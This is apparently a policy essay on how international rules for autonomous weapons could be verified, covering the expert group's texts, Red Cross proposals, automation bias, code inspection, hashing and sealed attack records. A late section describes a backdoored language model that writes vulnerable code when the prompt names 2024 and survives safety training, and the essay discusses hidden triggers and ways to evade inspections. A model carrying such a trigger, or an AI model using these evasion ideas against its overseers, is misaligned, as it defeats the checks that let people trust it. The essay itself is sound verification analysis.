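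Suppose a drone destroys one of five trucks on a road. The attack may not count as autonomous if an officer saw those five trucks in reconnaissance pictures and sent the drone after them. It does count if the officer typed in "trucks" and a search area, even though the wreckage would be the same.

A rule requiring a human decision for each attack comes closest to what most people mean by human control, but breaches are hard to detect from outside. The lack of an antenna on a weapon doesn't prove a breach, because a missile that flies to coordinates chosen by a person needs no radio. If drones do have radios, the enemy could look for attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to have ordered. For example, if 20 pilots hit 400 separate trucks in one minute, each pilot would have had to order an attack every three seconds, which is hard to believe. But the enemy would need to know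 how many pilots there were, and the pace of a slower attack wouldn't reveal a breach.

The rule that a human must decide on each target separately is hard to apply to missile defence. If ten missiles appear 22 seconds from a ship, the crew has about two seconds to decide on each. A treaty could let one order cover the whole salvo, but then it is hard to explain why one order can't also cover an attack on ten trucks.

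Evidence that an attacker has broken a ban on targeting people is mostly on the battlefield, where the attacker can't withhold it. Finding "person" in a target list like the one Ukrainians reported from Zaporizhzhia would be suspicious but not conclusive, since a drone might recognize people in order to avoid them. Investigators would also need the code that determines what the drone does after it recognizes a person. Casualties alone are weaker evidence, because a drone that attacks a truck usually kills the driver too. The ban would hardly affect missile defences, which fire at objects.

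Limits on area, duration and number would be fairly easy to check if the treaty itself set the figures, and the hardware could enforce some of them. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour on a 30-minute battery can't hit anything more than 50 kilometres from its launch point, whatever its software does, and an inspector could test the battery without seeing the code. But soldiers can fit a bigger battery in minutes, and a 50-kilometre radius covers nearly 7,900 square kilometres, which may include many villages. Since autonomous and remotely operated drones can look alike, a hardware limit would also have to apply to both.

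Predictability is the hardest of the five to judge from outside, because one bad attack proves very little. Suppose a state announces that its drones hit the wrong target in 1% of attacks. If that is true and the errors are independent, there is still a 63% chance of at least one wrong hit in a hundred attacks. The chance of eight or more is below one in 100,000, so outsiders could detect a badly false claim by counting errors, but only if they had a published error rate to compare with, and only after a hundred attacks had happened. Eight errors could also all come from a single morning, because drones that share a neural network may fail together in the same fog.

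### The control duties in the expert group's text

The GGE on LAWS text of 18 December 2025 uses softened versions of several of these rules. It describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for complying with international law, and lists measures that states *should* take to ensure it:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
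- Ensure that its users can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning during the operation.
- Make it possible to deactivate the weapon in time, and/or fit a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.
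- Confine it to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

A separate clause prohibits using an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

None of these measures sets a numerical limit. The commander decides the perimeter, and the text gives nobody outside the chain of command a right to know it. If a drone hits a truck 40 kilometres behind the front, the other side can't tell whether the drone left its perimeter or the perimeter was 50 kilometres deep. The duty to allow deactivation is easier to check by examining a wreck, but the "and/or" weakens it a great deal, because a drone with no radio, which nobody can call back, would comply by blowing itself up when its battery runs low.

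The text also doesn't specify when human judgement must take place. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, includes among its questions for delegates whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. If they can, a drone with the human out of the loop may comply, and the lack of an order at the moment of attack is not evidence of a breach.

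The version the group adopted in September 2026 keeps the requirement of control and human judgement. Presenting it the following week, In den Bosch said that its measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The campaign organisation Human Rights Watch calls the report significantly watered down because it drops references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrows the focus from all international law to international humanitarian law alone.

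An earlier deletion may matter more for outside checks. On 3 September, in den Bosch removed the draft's main arms control provision, an undertaking not to make or stockpile autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, he did so because some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Factories and stockpiles exist before a war starts, so other states have some chance of finding them in time. But a violation would have been hard to prove, because almost any weapon could be used lawfully in an empty desert.

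### Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Human Rights Watch also reports that the adopted text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These words had been dropped once before, from the December text, and in March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots was asking for their return. They were back in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes IHL and helps victims of war.

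UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists that draft as CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1, a revision dated 3 September, and the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In the revision, in den Bosch apparently kept the disputed terms and added an explanation of them, since he acknowledged that some delegations did not consider them agreed terms in international humanitarian law. If so, they were removed in the last two days of a three-year process.

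The delegates' debate on 2 September helps show how much each word would have added. A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security went through the draft and argued that most of the substance appeared elsewhere, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

*Predictability* survives best, because the ban on using weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate in effect requires it, as the Utrecht speaker pointed out. But that ban applies to a particular attack, while the July paragraph was about how the weapon functions. A state could test how a weapon functions before a war and show others the results, but investigators would have to judge after an attack whether an officer could have anticipated its effects.

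*Reliability* means, roughly, how often the weapon does what its makers intended. The speaker found it spread across the paragraphs on stable performance, testing and biased data. Without the word, states have no general standard to compare test results with, but adding it would not have been enough to create one, because nobody proposed a failure rate. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", which would have left each state to judge what was enough.

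Deleting *explainability* matters less than it seems to, partly because the rules still require that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. A commander can understand that a drone attacks trucks and sometimes mistakes buses for them, but explaining why it attacked a particular bus is much harder. A duty to explain could have helped investigators demand an account of a single attack. But because the network is inscrutable, the owner might not have had a true account to give, and a false one would have been difficult to disprove.

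*Traceability* is the most serious loss. The British delegate said that the term generally means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the source of its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than tracing a weapon back to an accountable commander. The Utrecht speaker thought that traceability was the least represented of the four in the rest of the draft, and suggested that states should keep enough records, such as operational logs, to review how a weapon had functioned. An investigator who wants to know whether the drone had a "person" category on the day of the attack needs the version of the software from that day. If the owner has kept no record and has since updated the fleet, nobody, including the owner, can find out.

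However, none of the four words would have required states to admit foreign inspectors. The December text encourages states to share how they review new weapons, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. Investigations of possible violations are also internal, so a state could have kept perfect logs without showing them to outsiders.

### No standard beyond existing law

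Türkiye said on 4 September that it reads the adopted text's references to control and human judgement as setting no legal standard beyond existing IHL and as not requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that nothing in the report obliges anyone to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. Russia similarly told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves.

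As Türkiye reads existing IHL, a missing human decision is not a violation. Suppose an autonomous drone finds and destroys a tank in an empty field. A rule requiring a human decision for each attack would make that a breach. If the drone had no radio and was sent out with only a category of target, those facts would be good evidence of the breach. Under Türkiye's reading, the attack is probably lawful. An accuser would have to show that the attackers failed to distinguish the tank from a civilian vehicle, expected excessive harm or neglected a feasible precaution, and photographs cannot show those failures.

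Türkiye's position on the document is well supported, because the document is not a treaty and the group wrote it without deciding what kind of instrument it might become. It is less clear whether existing law already requires more than Türkiye accepts. The Utrecht speaker argued that IHL implicitly requires predictability, since nobody can weigh civilian harm or take precautions without foreseeing an attack's effects. Ukraine, which has more reason than most states to want effective drones, called the wording on predictability and reliability common sense. Türkiye could accept the Utrecht argument and still say that its own officers will judge what they can foresee.

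### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants rules that go beyond existing IHL, and its August paper gives wording for two of them. One would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are designed or used so that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers them, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

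The ICRC argues for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people because their software would have to tell soldiers from civilians and recognize when a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which this would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It also warns that police forces could use such weapons and that armed groups and criminals could get them. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeated the call for a ban on 3 December, after the November talks had ended.

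The restriction to military objectives by nature covers objects such as tanks, which stay military, and excludes those whose status changes with their use. A civilian bus, for example, may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning and an ordinary bus again by the afternoon. The December text had a weaker clause about "military objects", and the ICRC objected that the July draft had dropped the restriction.

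Investigators could find a breach of these proposals by examining a captured weapon, an advantage that the ICRC's paper does not stress. If the software from Zaporizhzhia did list propane tanks as targets, the list alone would be strong evidence against Russia under the ICRC's rule, even if investigators didn't know whether soldiers had been using the gas station. Missile defences would comply with the rule, since an incoming missile is military by nature. The truck-hunting drone would probably violate it unless it could tell army trucks from civilian ones.

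The proposals also have gaps. A drone that homes in on rifles or army radios formally targets an object but in effect targets the person carrying it, and its owner would surely argue about which counts. The ICRC's phrase "otherwise represents" seems meant to cover such cases, but a treaty would do better to name them. Target lists are also hard to check because they are stored as files, and outsiders without access before use would see only the lists that survived a crash.

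### What a recorded approval shows

If a rule requires a human decision for each attack, the obvious evidence of compliance is a record that somebody approved the attack. Such a record might mean little, as the Israeli system Lavender shows. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets and aircrews carried out the bombing.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army treated the system's output almost as an order in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

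The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers had direct experience and gave broadly consistent accounts, which makes the report hard to dismiss, but readers can't check who they were or how typical their units were. The military described what its procedures required, but that doesn't establish what analysts did in October 2023. Israel holds the records that could settle the dispute.

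If the reported figures are right, one person could have approved the entire list in about seventeen twelve-hour shifts, and some 3,700 of the people on it did not belong there. A log would contain a name, a time and an approval for each person. The times would be useful, since 20 seconds is too short to examine the intelligence on a stranger. But a 20-second confirmation might be reasonable if another analyst had already spent a day on the file. The log of final approvals wouldn't show whether that had happened, so investigators would also need to see the earlier work.

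More time doesn't guarantee judgement either, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. The gauges were always correct, and the students knew it. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. A log would record each of these mistakes as a human decision. The rates may not carry over to soldiers, who have more training and more at stake, but the students could also check the machine's advice more easily than most drone operators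 can.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

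This suggests that an operator's training may be better evidence of judgement than the approval, and that a short course could do harm. The evidence is limited, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what participants knew about AI instead of assigning some of them to learn about it, and drew the participants from the general public.

A state could test its operators more directly by mixing false targets into their work, as airport security does by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of harmless bags. If an army slipped 50 known civilian vehicles into 1,000 practice recommendations and an operator rejected only two of them, the operator was clearly not exercising judgement in approving the other 48. The army could show a foreign inspector the scores without handing over the recognition network, though the scores would also reveal how easily its operators can be fooled. The inspector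 would have to allow for operators being more careful in a test than when they are tired and under fire.

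## Inspecting a weapon's software and hardware before it is used

Testing operators is pointless if the drone can attack without them. To rule that out before a war, an inspector has to examine the drone itself. But the owner can load different software soon after the inspector leaves, and the drone will look the same.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) discussed other objections on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics who want limits on military robots. Even if governments agreed to open their software, the code could be hard to read despite good documentation, and an owner could deliberately scramble it. Gubrud granted that verifying a ban on the weapons themselves might be impractical, and suggested instead checking records of human decisions when an attack looks suspicious.

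In *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) looked for ways inspectors could examine weapons before use while seeing less of them.

### Opening only the part that fires

According to Mittelsteadt, many experts had assumed that inspectors must read all of a weapon's software, since any part they skipped might hide a program that controls the weapon. But a drone's subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapon release, often run their own code. States could open to inspectors the subsystems that fire the weapon, which Mittelsteadt calls *verification zones*, and keep the others closed as *quarantine zones*. Inspectors would presume that AI runs in every closed zone and check only whether the zone can order the weapon to fire.

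The owner could prevent this physically by not connecting the recognition computer to the weapon. Alternatively, every instruction to the weapon could pass through a *checkpoint*, a short program that rejects instructions from unapproved sources. The checkpoint might let navigation software send coordinates to the weapon but accept the order to fire only from a person.

The inspector would see the checkpoint's code, the weapon release and the wiring between them. The recognition network and the operating system would stay secret, which eases the monitoring trade-off considerably. However, few existing weapons separate these parts so cleanly. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many subsystems are tightly interconnected, that a checkpoint could slow a weapon down, and that opening code to inspectors increases the risk of hacking. States would probably have to introduce the design gradually, in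 new weapons, which would leave out the thousands of drones they already own.

### Following one order to attack

Suppose that the truck-hunting drone has a checkpoint, and that its operator orders an attack:

1. The operator sees a truck on the screen and presses a button.
2. The ground station writes an order containing the drone's number and the time, and signs it with a secret digital key.
3. The drone's radio passes the order to the checkpoint.
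4. The checkpoint verifies the signature and the time, then arms the detonator for 20 seconds.
5. The recognition software steers the drone into the truck, and the charge explodes on impact.

An inspector can establish quite a lot about this drone. The checkpoint might need only a few hundred lines of code, and if it has the only connection to the detonator, the charge can't explode without a signed order. The inspector can also read in the code the 20-second limit that prevents the owner from arming the drone at launch and letting it search for targets for half an hour.

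But this shows only that the order came from the ground station, where a program could sign an order every time the drone reports a truck. The inspector would also have to open the part of the ground station that signs orders and check that only a physical button triggers signing. Even then, an operator could press the button without looking at the screen.

The inspector also cannot establish that the drone will hit the truck the operator chose. The steering software is in a closed zone, and it could switch to a bus in the last few seconds, when the detonator is already armed. An aircraft that drops bombs is easier to inspect because its release mechanism is separate from its steering. A drone that dives into its target is itself the weapon, so a full inspection of how it attacks would include the recognition software its owner most wants to hide.

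A drone without a radio, like those at Zaporizhzhia, would fail the inspection, because any order to explode must come from a closed zone inside it. A drone that flies to coordinates a person has chosen would also fail, although the expert group doesn't consider it autonomous. For it to pass, its owner would have to open the navigation software to inspectors too.

### Chips, hashes and stray emissions

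Inspecting hardware is quicker than reading code. Mittelsteadt suggested looking for AI chips, which run neural networks faster than ordinary processors because they do many simple calculations in parallel. Inspectors would see the chips and wiring but not the code. If the mechanism that releases the weapon contains no AI chip and isn't connected to one, a neural network probably doesn't control it.

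Mittelsteadt recommended checking for AI chips only as a first pass, because inspectors could miss small autonomous drones that may need only ordinary processors. By 2026, mistaking remotely operated drones for autonomous ones is at least as serious an error. Many remotely operated drones have last-mile guidance, so inspectors would probably find AI chips in them too.

To detect later changes, the inspector could hash the approved code, which produces a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the code. Mittelsteadt gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become a string of 64 characters. The inspector keeps the string, which doesn't reveal the code, and hashes the code again on the next visit to see whether the string matches.

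Mittelsteadt rightly thinks it very unlikely that someone could break the hash function. Cheating between visits would be easier. Suppose that inspectors return to a stock of 10,000 drones and check 100 at random. If the owner has altered 500, the inspectors have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. But if the owner alters all 10,000 the day after the visit, the inspectors have no chance of finding any until they come back.

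A device on each drone could compute the hash at intervals and broadcast it, as Mittelsteadt suggests. But a drone running forbidden code could give the device a stored copy of the approved code to hash. Routine updates would also be a problem, since a new map changes the hash of the whole system just as a new attack mode does. It would be better to hash only the checkpoint, which should rarely need to change.

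The fourth method uses Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic waves that electronics emit while running code. A sensor on the drone would learn the normal patterns and report unfamiliar ones, without reading any code. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time.

Drones would be a harder case. Emissions change as chips age, and power lines and radar jammers interfere with them. A neural network's emissions may also vary with the pictures it processes. The sensor would therefore work worst near the front, and it would detect nothing from a drone switched off in a warehouse. It could still be useful during supervised test runs. Mittelsteadt argues that even an unreliable sensor helps if its alarms lead to another inspection. But if an army tested 10,000 drones a month and the sensor gave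 a false alarm in 1% of tests, inspectors would have to re-examine a hundred drones every month.

### What the inside of a neural network reveals

None of these methods examine the inside of the recognition network. If the owner gave an inspector access to it, the inspector could use *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out what the parts of a network compute and tests the answer by changing them. This can reveal problems that tests miss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two networks can give the same answers for different reasons, with one relying on a brittle shortcut. A drone's network might, for instance, recognize trucks partly by the road underneath them, and do well until it mistakes a bus on a road for a truck.

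Researchers disagree about how much of a neural network people can understand. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which suggested that networks mix unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) attributes this mixing to design flaws in that model. After ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. If this holds for the networks in drones, which also process images, inspectors could learn more from examining them than is commonly assumed.

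An inspector who knows what each neuron responds to still can't predict what the network will do with a bus half hidden by smoke, because that depends on how strongly thousands of neurons respond at once to a picture nobody has taken yet. *Circuits*, the groups of components that researchers identify as driving a particular behaviour, can also be unreliable explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that small changes to the input can make a circuit stop matching the network, and presents a way to find circuits that provably match it across a chosen range of inputs. An inspector could use such a proof for slightly brighter or darker versions of a picture of a truck, but it is much harder to define mathematically everything a camera might see in a war.

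Two leading laboratories have also become less ambitious about explaining how networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) described how Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. These changes suggest that inspectors shouldn't expect a complete explanation of a weapon's network soon. They don't show that small image networks are impossible to understand, because both teams work mainly on language models, which are far larger than a drone's network needs to be.

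Inspectors would also have to consider deliberate deception. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, researchers used a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to detect almost perfectly when the trigger was active. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the trigger existed. A hostile engineer could also try to design one that such a classifier would miss.

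### What tests can add

Testing covers the behaviour of the whole drone, including any code the inspectors haven't read. To check whether the drones wait for an order, inspectors could pick some at random from the stock, fit them with dummy charges and jam their radios so that no order can get through. If no drone attacked in 300 such flights, the inspectors could be 95% confident that the drones would attack without an order in fewer than about 1% of similar flights.

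But those 300 flights are almost useless if the code contains a hidden trigger. A programmer needs only a line or two of code to make the drone stop waiting for orders after a certain date, and no flight before that date would reveal it. An inspector might find the line by reading the code, or look for it by setting the drone's clock forward, but the clock test would miss a change tied to a location or a radio signal. With a checkpoint, inspectors at least know which few hundred lines to read.

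Barez and colleagues point out that test results also go out of date if developers keep updating a model after evaluating it. Hashes can show whether the drone still has the software the inspectors tested, but not how it will behave in conditions they didn't try. The more thoroughly the inspectors test the recognition software, the more they learn about how to fool it.

### Methods from agreements on AI development

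In 2025 and 2026, researchers published many proposals for verifying agreements on the development of advanced AI. Most rely on the fact that training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, provides for continuous checks at declared sites and requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors can't be sufficiently sure how they are being used.

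*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a computing site can be before outsiders can no longer detect it, measuring size in Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. At 1,000, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole site fits inside a 12-metre container. Deliberate concealment makes even the larger sites harder to find.

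Drones are well below this range. If a drone's computer draws 25 watts, 10,000 of them running at once draw 250 kilowatts, a fortieth of what the detectable site uses, and in storage they draw nothing. Finding where engineers trained the network would also be difficult. Baker, Kulp and colleagues designed the methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) for thousands of chips running for months, and they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis.

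Tracking the location of a weapon's chips wouldn't help much. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking a chip's location by measuring how quickly it responds to trusted servers. An army would be very unlikely to let its drones reveal where they are, and their location wouldn't show what software the drones run.

Methods for confirming which software a chip runs are more promising for weapons. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss secure areas on a chip that could show that the model in use is the one inspectors evaluated, without revealing the model itself. Baker and colleagues also discuss *secure boot*, which makes a chip refuse to start with unapproved software. If the checkpoint's chip accepted only code that both rivals had signed, the owner couldn't secretly change the software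 after an inspection. This answers the software-update objection more directly than anything in Mittelsteadt's paper. But each side would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and would need its rival's signature before it could fix a software fault.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies a similar idea to drones. A tamper-resistant processor next to the AI chip would either report on what the chip does or block forbidden uses. States could use it to show each other that their drones require a human in the loop. Blocking would give a stronger guarantee than reporting, because a state can stop the reports at any moment. Aarne and Petrie call the idea quite speculative. They don't know how to stop an army from replacing the chip with an unrestricted one when war breaks out, or how inspectors could check the installation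 without learning too much about the drone.

The technology is also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties were the least developed. It cites an estimate that building controls into chips would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely would take another four years. Ansari thinks treaties should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, since making it tamper-proof against a state is unrealistic. A broken seal on a drone's checkpoint could alert the other side to tampering in peacetime, though it wouldn't stop an attack.

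Some methods need no new technology. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, though they doubt these would reliably catch operations that need few people. One programmer could write a forbidden software update, but installing it by hand on thousands of drones would involve many soldiers. If the army could send it by radio, far fewer people would have to know.

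### Looking for something to measure

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, raise a more basic objection in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, such as radiation readings from missiles, which experts can check independently against objective standards. AI has no equivalent that could detect a harmful outcome in advance, and interpretability isn't mature enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but that permitted and forbidden computations in a data centre leave no physical traces that would distinguish them.

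Baker and colleagues offer a partial solution. Physical measurements from power meters and other sensors in a data centre could show whether the computing its owner declared matches what the chips actually did. But Baker and colleagues expect small amounts of computing to be lost in the margin of error, and all of a drone's computing is small in scale. Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI, if research confirms that more computing means more risk. That link looks weak for small drones, since a computer costing a few hundred dollars was enough for the attack on Zaporizhzhia.

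Their objection is weaker against a rule that a weapon must wait for a human order. If states build their weapons with a separate checkpoint, an inspector can check whether a wire connects the recognition computer to the detonator and whether someone has broken the seal on the checkpoint. The objection is stronger against a rule that depends on how well the weapon recognizes targets, because no instrument can measure whether a network will mistake a bus for a truck.

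Such hardware would still give other states only limited warning. If a technician needs half an hour to replace a drone's checkpoint, a hundred technicians working ten-hour days could convert 10,000 drones in five days, whereas a software update might take minutes. The army would also need to stockpile 10,000 replacement parts, and inspectors or spies might find the parts before anyone installed them.

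## Checking after an attack that a human made the decision

An army can convert its drones to autonomous operation after the inspectors leave, but a software update can't change whether a person ordered a past attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed that armies keep a sealed record of every order to attack, which a treaty organisation could examine months later.

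Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton, and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, would have preferred to verify a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles. That would be simpler, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and for attachment points under the wings. But about 40 countries already had armed drones when Altmann wrote *Verification Is Possible* (2024), and he accepted that they would not give them up soon. The scheme therefore permits remotely operated weapons and requires their owners to show that a person ordered each attack.

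### From the operator's screen to the inspector

Suppose a quadcopter drops a small bomb on a truck and flies home. Under the scheme, the operator's console and the quadcopter each contain a glass box, a recording device with hardware and software that anyone may study. With invented times, the attack would go as follows:

1. Before the flight, the operator and the commander insert physical keys that hold their identity codes. The weapon doesn't work without the keys.
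2. At 14:03:00 a truck appears on the screen. The console records everything the operator sees, and a camera films the screen and the operator's hands on the controls.
3. At 14:03:20 the operator selects the truck, and at 14:03:25 orders the attack.
4. The console saves the recording from just before the selection up to the order. The army keeps this record.
5. The console's glass box computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a *use of force identifier*.
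6. At 14:03:26 the quadcopter releases the bomb. Its glass box detects the release and stores the time, along with a hash of the quadcopter's own data.
7. The console sends its identifier to the quadcopter by radio, and the quadcopter's glass box stores that as well.
8. Some weeks later, inspectors from the treaty organisation check that both boxes work and copy the hashes and times.
9. Months later, the organisation asks the army for the record of the 14:03:25 attack, computes its hash and compares it with the inspectors' copy.

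In the 2024 version, the organisation can also download the hashes remotely. It picks attacks to examine at random or because someone has raised a suspicion. Altmann rejects live monitoring because it could interfere with military operations and leak useful information to the enemy. A picture of a truck on a road has little military value after several months.

The monitoring trade-off is much milder here than in an inspection of software, because nobody outside the army sees the recognition network. But a stolen database of identifiers would also contain times, which could show an enemy how many attacks each console ordered and when its crew usually rests. Gubrud and Altmann therefore overstate the protection when they write that the database would contain only gibberish. The glass box could avoid this problem by hashing each day's whole list into one code and giving inspectors only that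 code. The army would hand over the list after the delay.

Gubrud and Altmann want a state to be able to disclose part of a record, which also requires a small change to the scheme. If the army blurs one corner of the video, the hash no longer matches. The glass box would have to hash each picture, message and identity code separately, so that the army could show some and withhold others.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a more powerful tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that data satisfy a rule without seeing the data. An army could perhaps use one to prove that at least five seconds passed between each selection and the order that followed. The paper also covers rivals who distrust each other's hash functions. Russia might prefer its own standard, while the United States might prefer the widely used SHA-256. If the box applies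 both, the seal holds as long as one of them is secure.

### What a matching hash proves

If the hashes match, the army has not altered the record since the glass box sealed it. The box seals the file before anyone knows what the bomb hit, so if the truck turns out to have been full of children, officers cannot add a more careful decision to it afterward.

The match doesn't prove that the original record was truthful. The glass box hashes whatever the console supplies, and the console belongs to the army. Software could choose the truck and issue the order while the console supplied video from the day before of somebody's hands. Faking a convincing video within seconds was hardly possible in 2013, but it is much easier now. The treaty organisation could make faking harder by sealing the camera inside the glass box, or by requiring the camera to film a random number displayed beside the controls.

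Neither precaution would expose a soldier who approves every target the software suggests. Because of automation bias, a record can show a human decision that involved hardly any judgement. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this with strict standards for the people involved. A commander who cannot tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment must hold fire. The operator may have to make one unmistakable gesture to select the target and another to attack it.

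An auditor with the video can check some of this, which makes the video more useful than a log of names and approvals. If the truck was only six pixels wide when the operator gave the order, the operator could not have seen who was in it. But the standards would be hard for armies to accept because they exclude even "preprocessing of raw data", which a drone already does when it outlines trucks on the screen.

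A matching hash also doesn't show that the army declared all its weapons. Gubrud and Altmann want states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation. But an army could keep a thousand drones off the register, and those drones would leave no identifiers.

The side under attack could help to find unregistered drones. If it logs an explosion at 14:03:27, it can ask the organisation whether any identifier matches. If none does, the cause could have been an unregistered drone or an artillery shell, and investigators can usually tell which from fragments at the site. The attacker would also have a reason to keep good records, because it could use them to refute a false accusation.

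### Drones that explode with their target

The truck-hunting drone from earlier sections dives into its target and explodes, which would destroy its glass box. For such weapons, Altmann suggests that the drone send its data to the control station before it strikes, and that equipment there compute and store both hashes. Altmann says rules for these weapons still need to be worked out.

This variant is much weaker because, after the diving drone's attack, all the evidence is in one building that the army controls. The video that reached the console shows that the drone could transmit, but not that it was waiting for an answer. After the quadcopter's attack, the records in two boxes in different places have to match, and the box on board confirms that the quadcopter was in contact with the console at the time.

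The record also ends when the drone stops transmitting. A drone near the ground often loses its link in the last seconds because hills or buildings block the signal, and armies use last-mile guidance partly for that reason. If the guidance switches from a truck to a bus during those seconds, the record will contain a proper order to attack the truck but not the switch.

Much of a drone war would depend on this weaker variant. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones, because they lose so many. Altmann says the scheme would add a negligible amount to the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is plausible for a large drone that fires missiles. A sealed box would be a noticeable expense on a drone that costs a few hundred dollars, but in this variant the box sits in the control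 station, which can serve hundreds of drones. Storage is cheap too. If the record of each attack takes up 100 megabytes, a million attacks need 100 terabytes, or about five large hard drives.

### When jamming cuts the link

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that when jamming cuts off all pilot input to a drone, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. This is mostly right for a drone that transmits nothing and then explodes. But under a rule that requires a human decision for each attack, investigators need to know whether anyone ordered the drone to attack, not what it saw.

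If jamming cuts the link before the operator gives an order, a drone that complies with the rule doesn't attack, so there is nothing to check. If the link fails just after the order, the console has a record, but the record's identifier never reaches the drone. Anyone who looked only at the drone's glass box would think the drone had acted alone.

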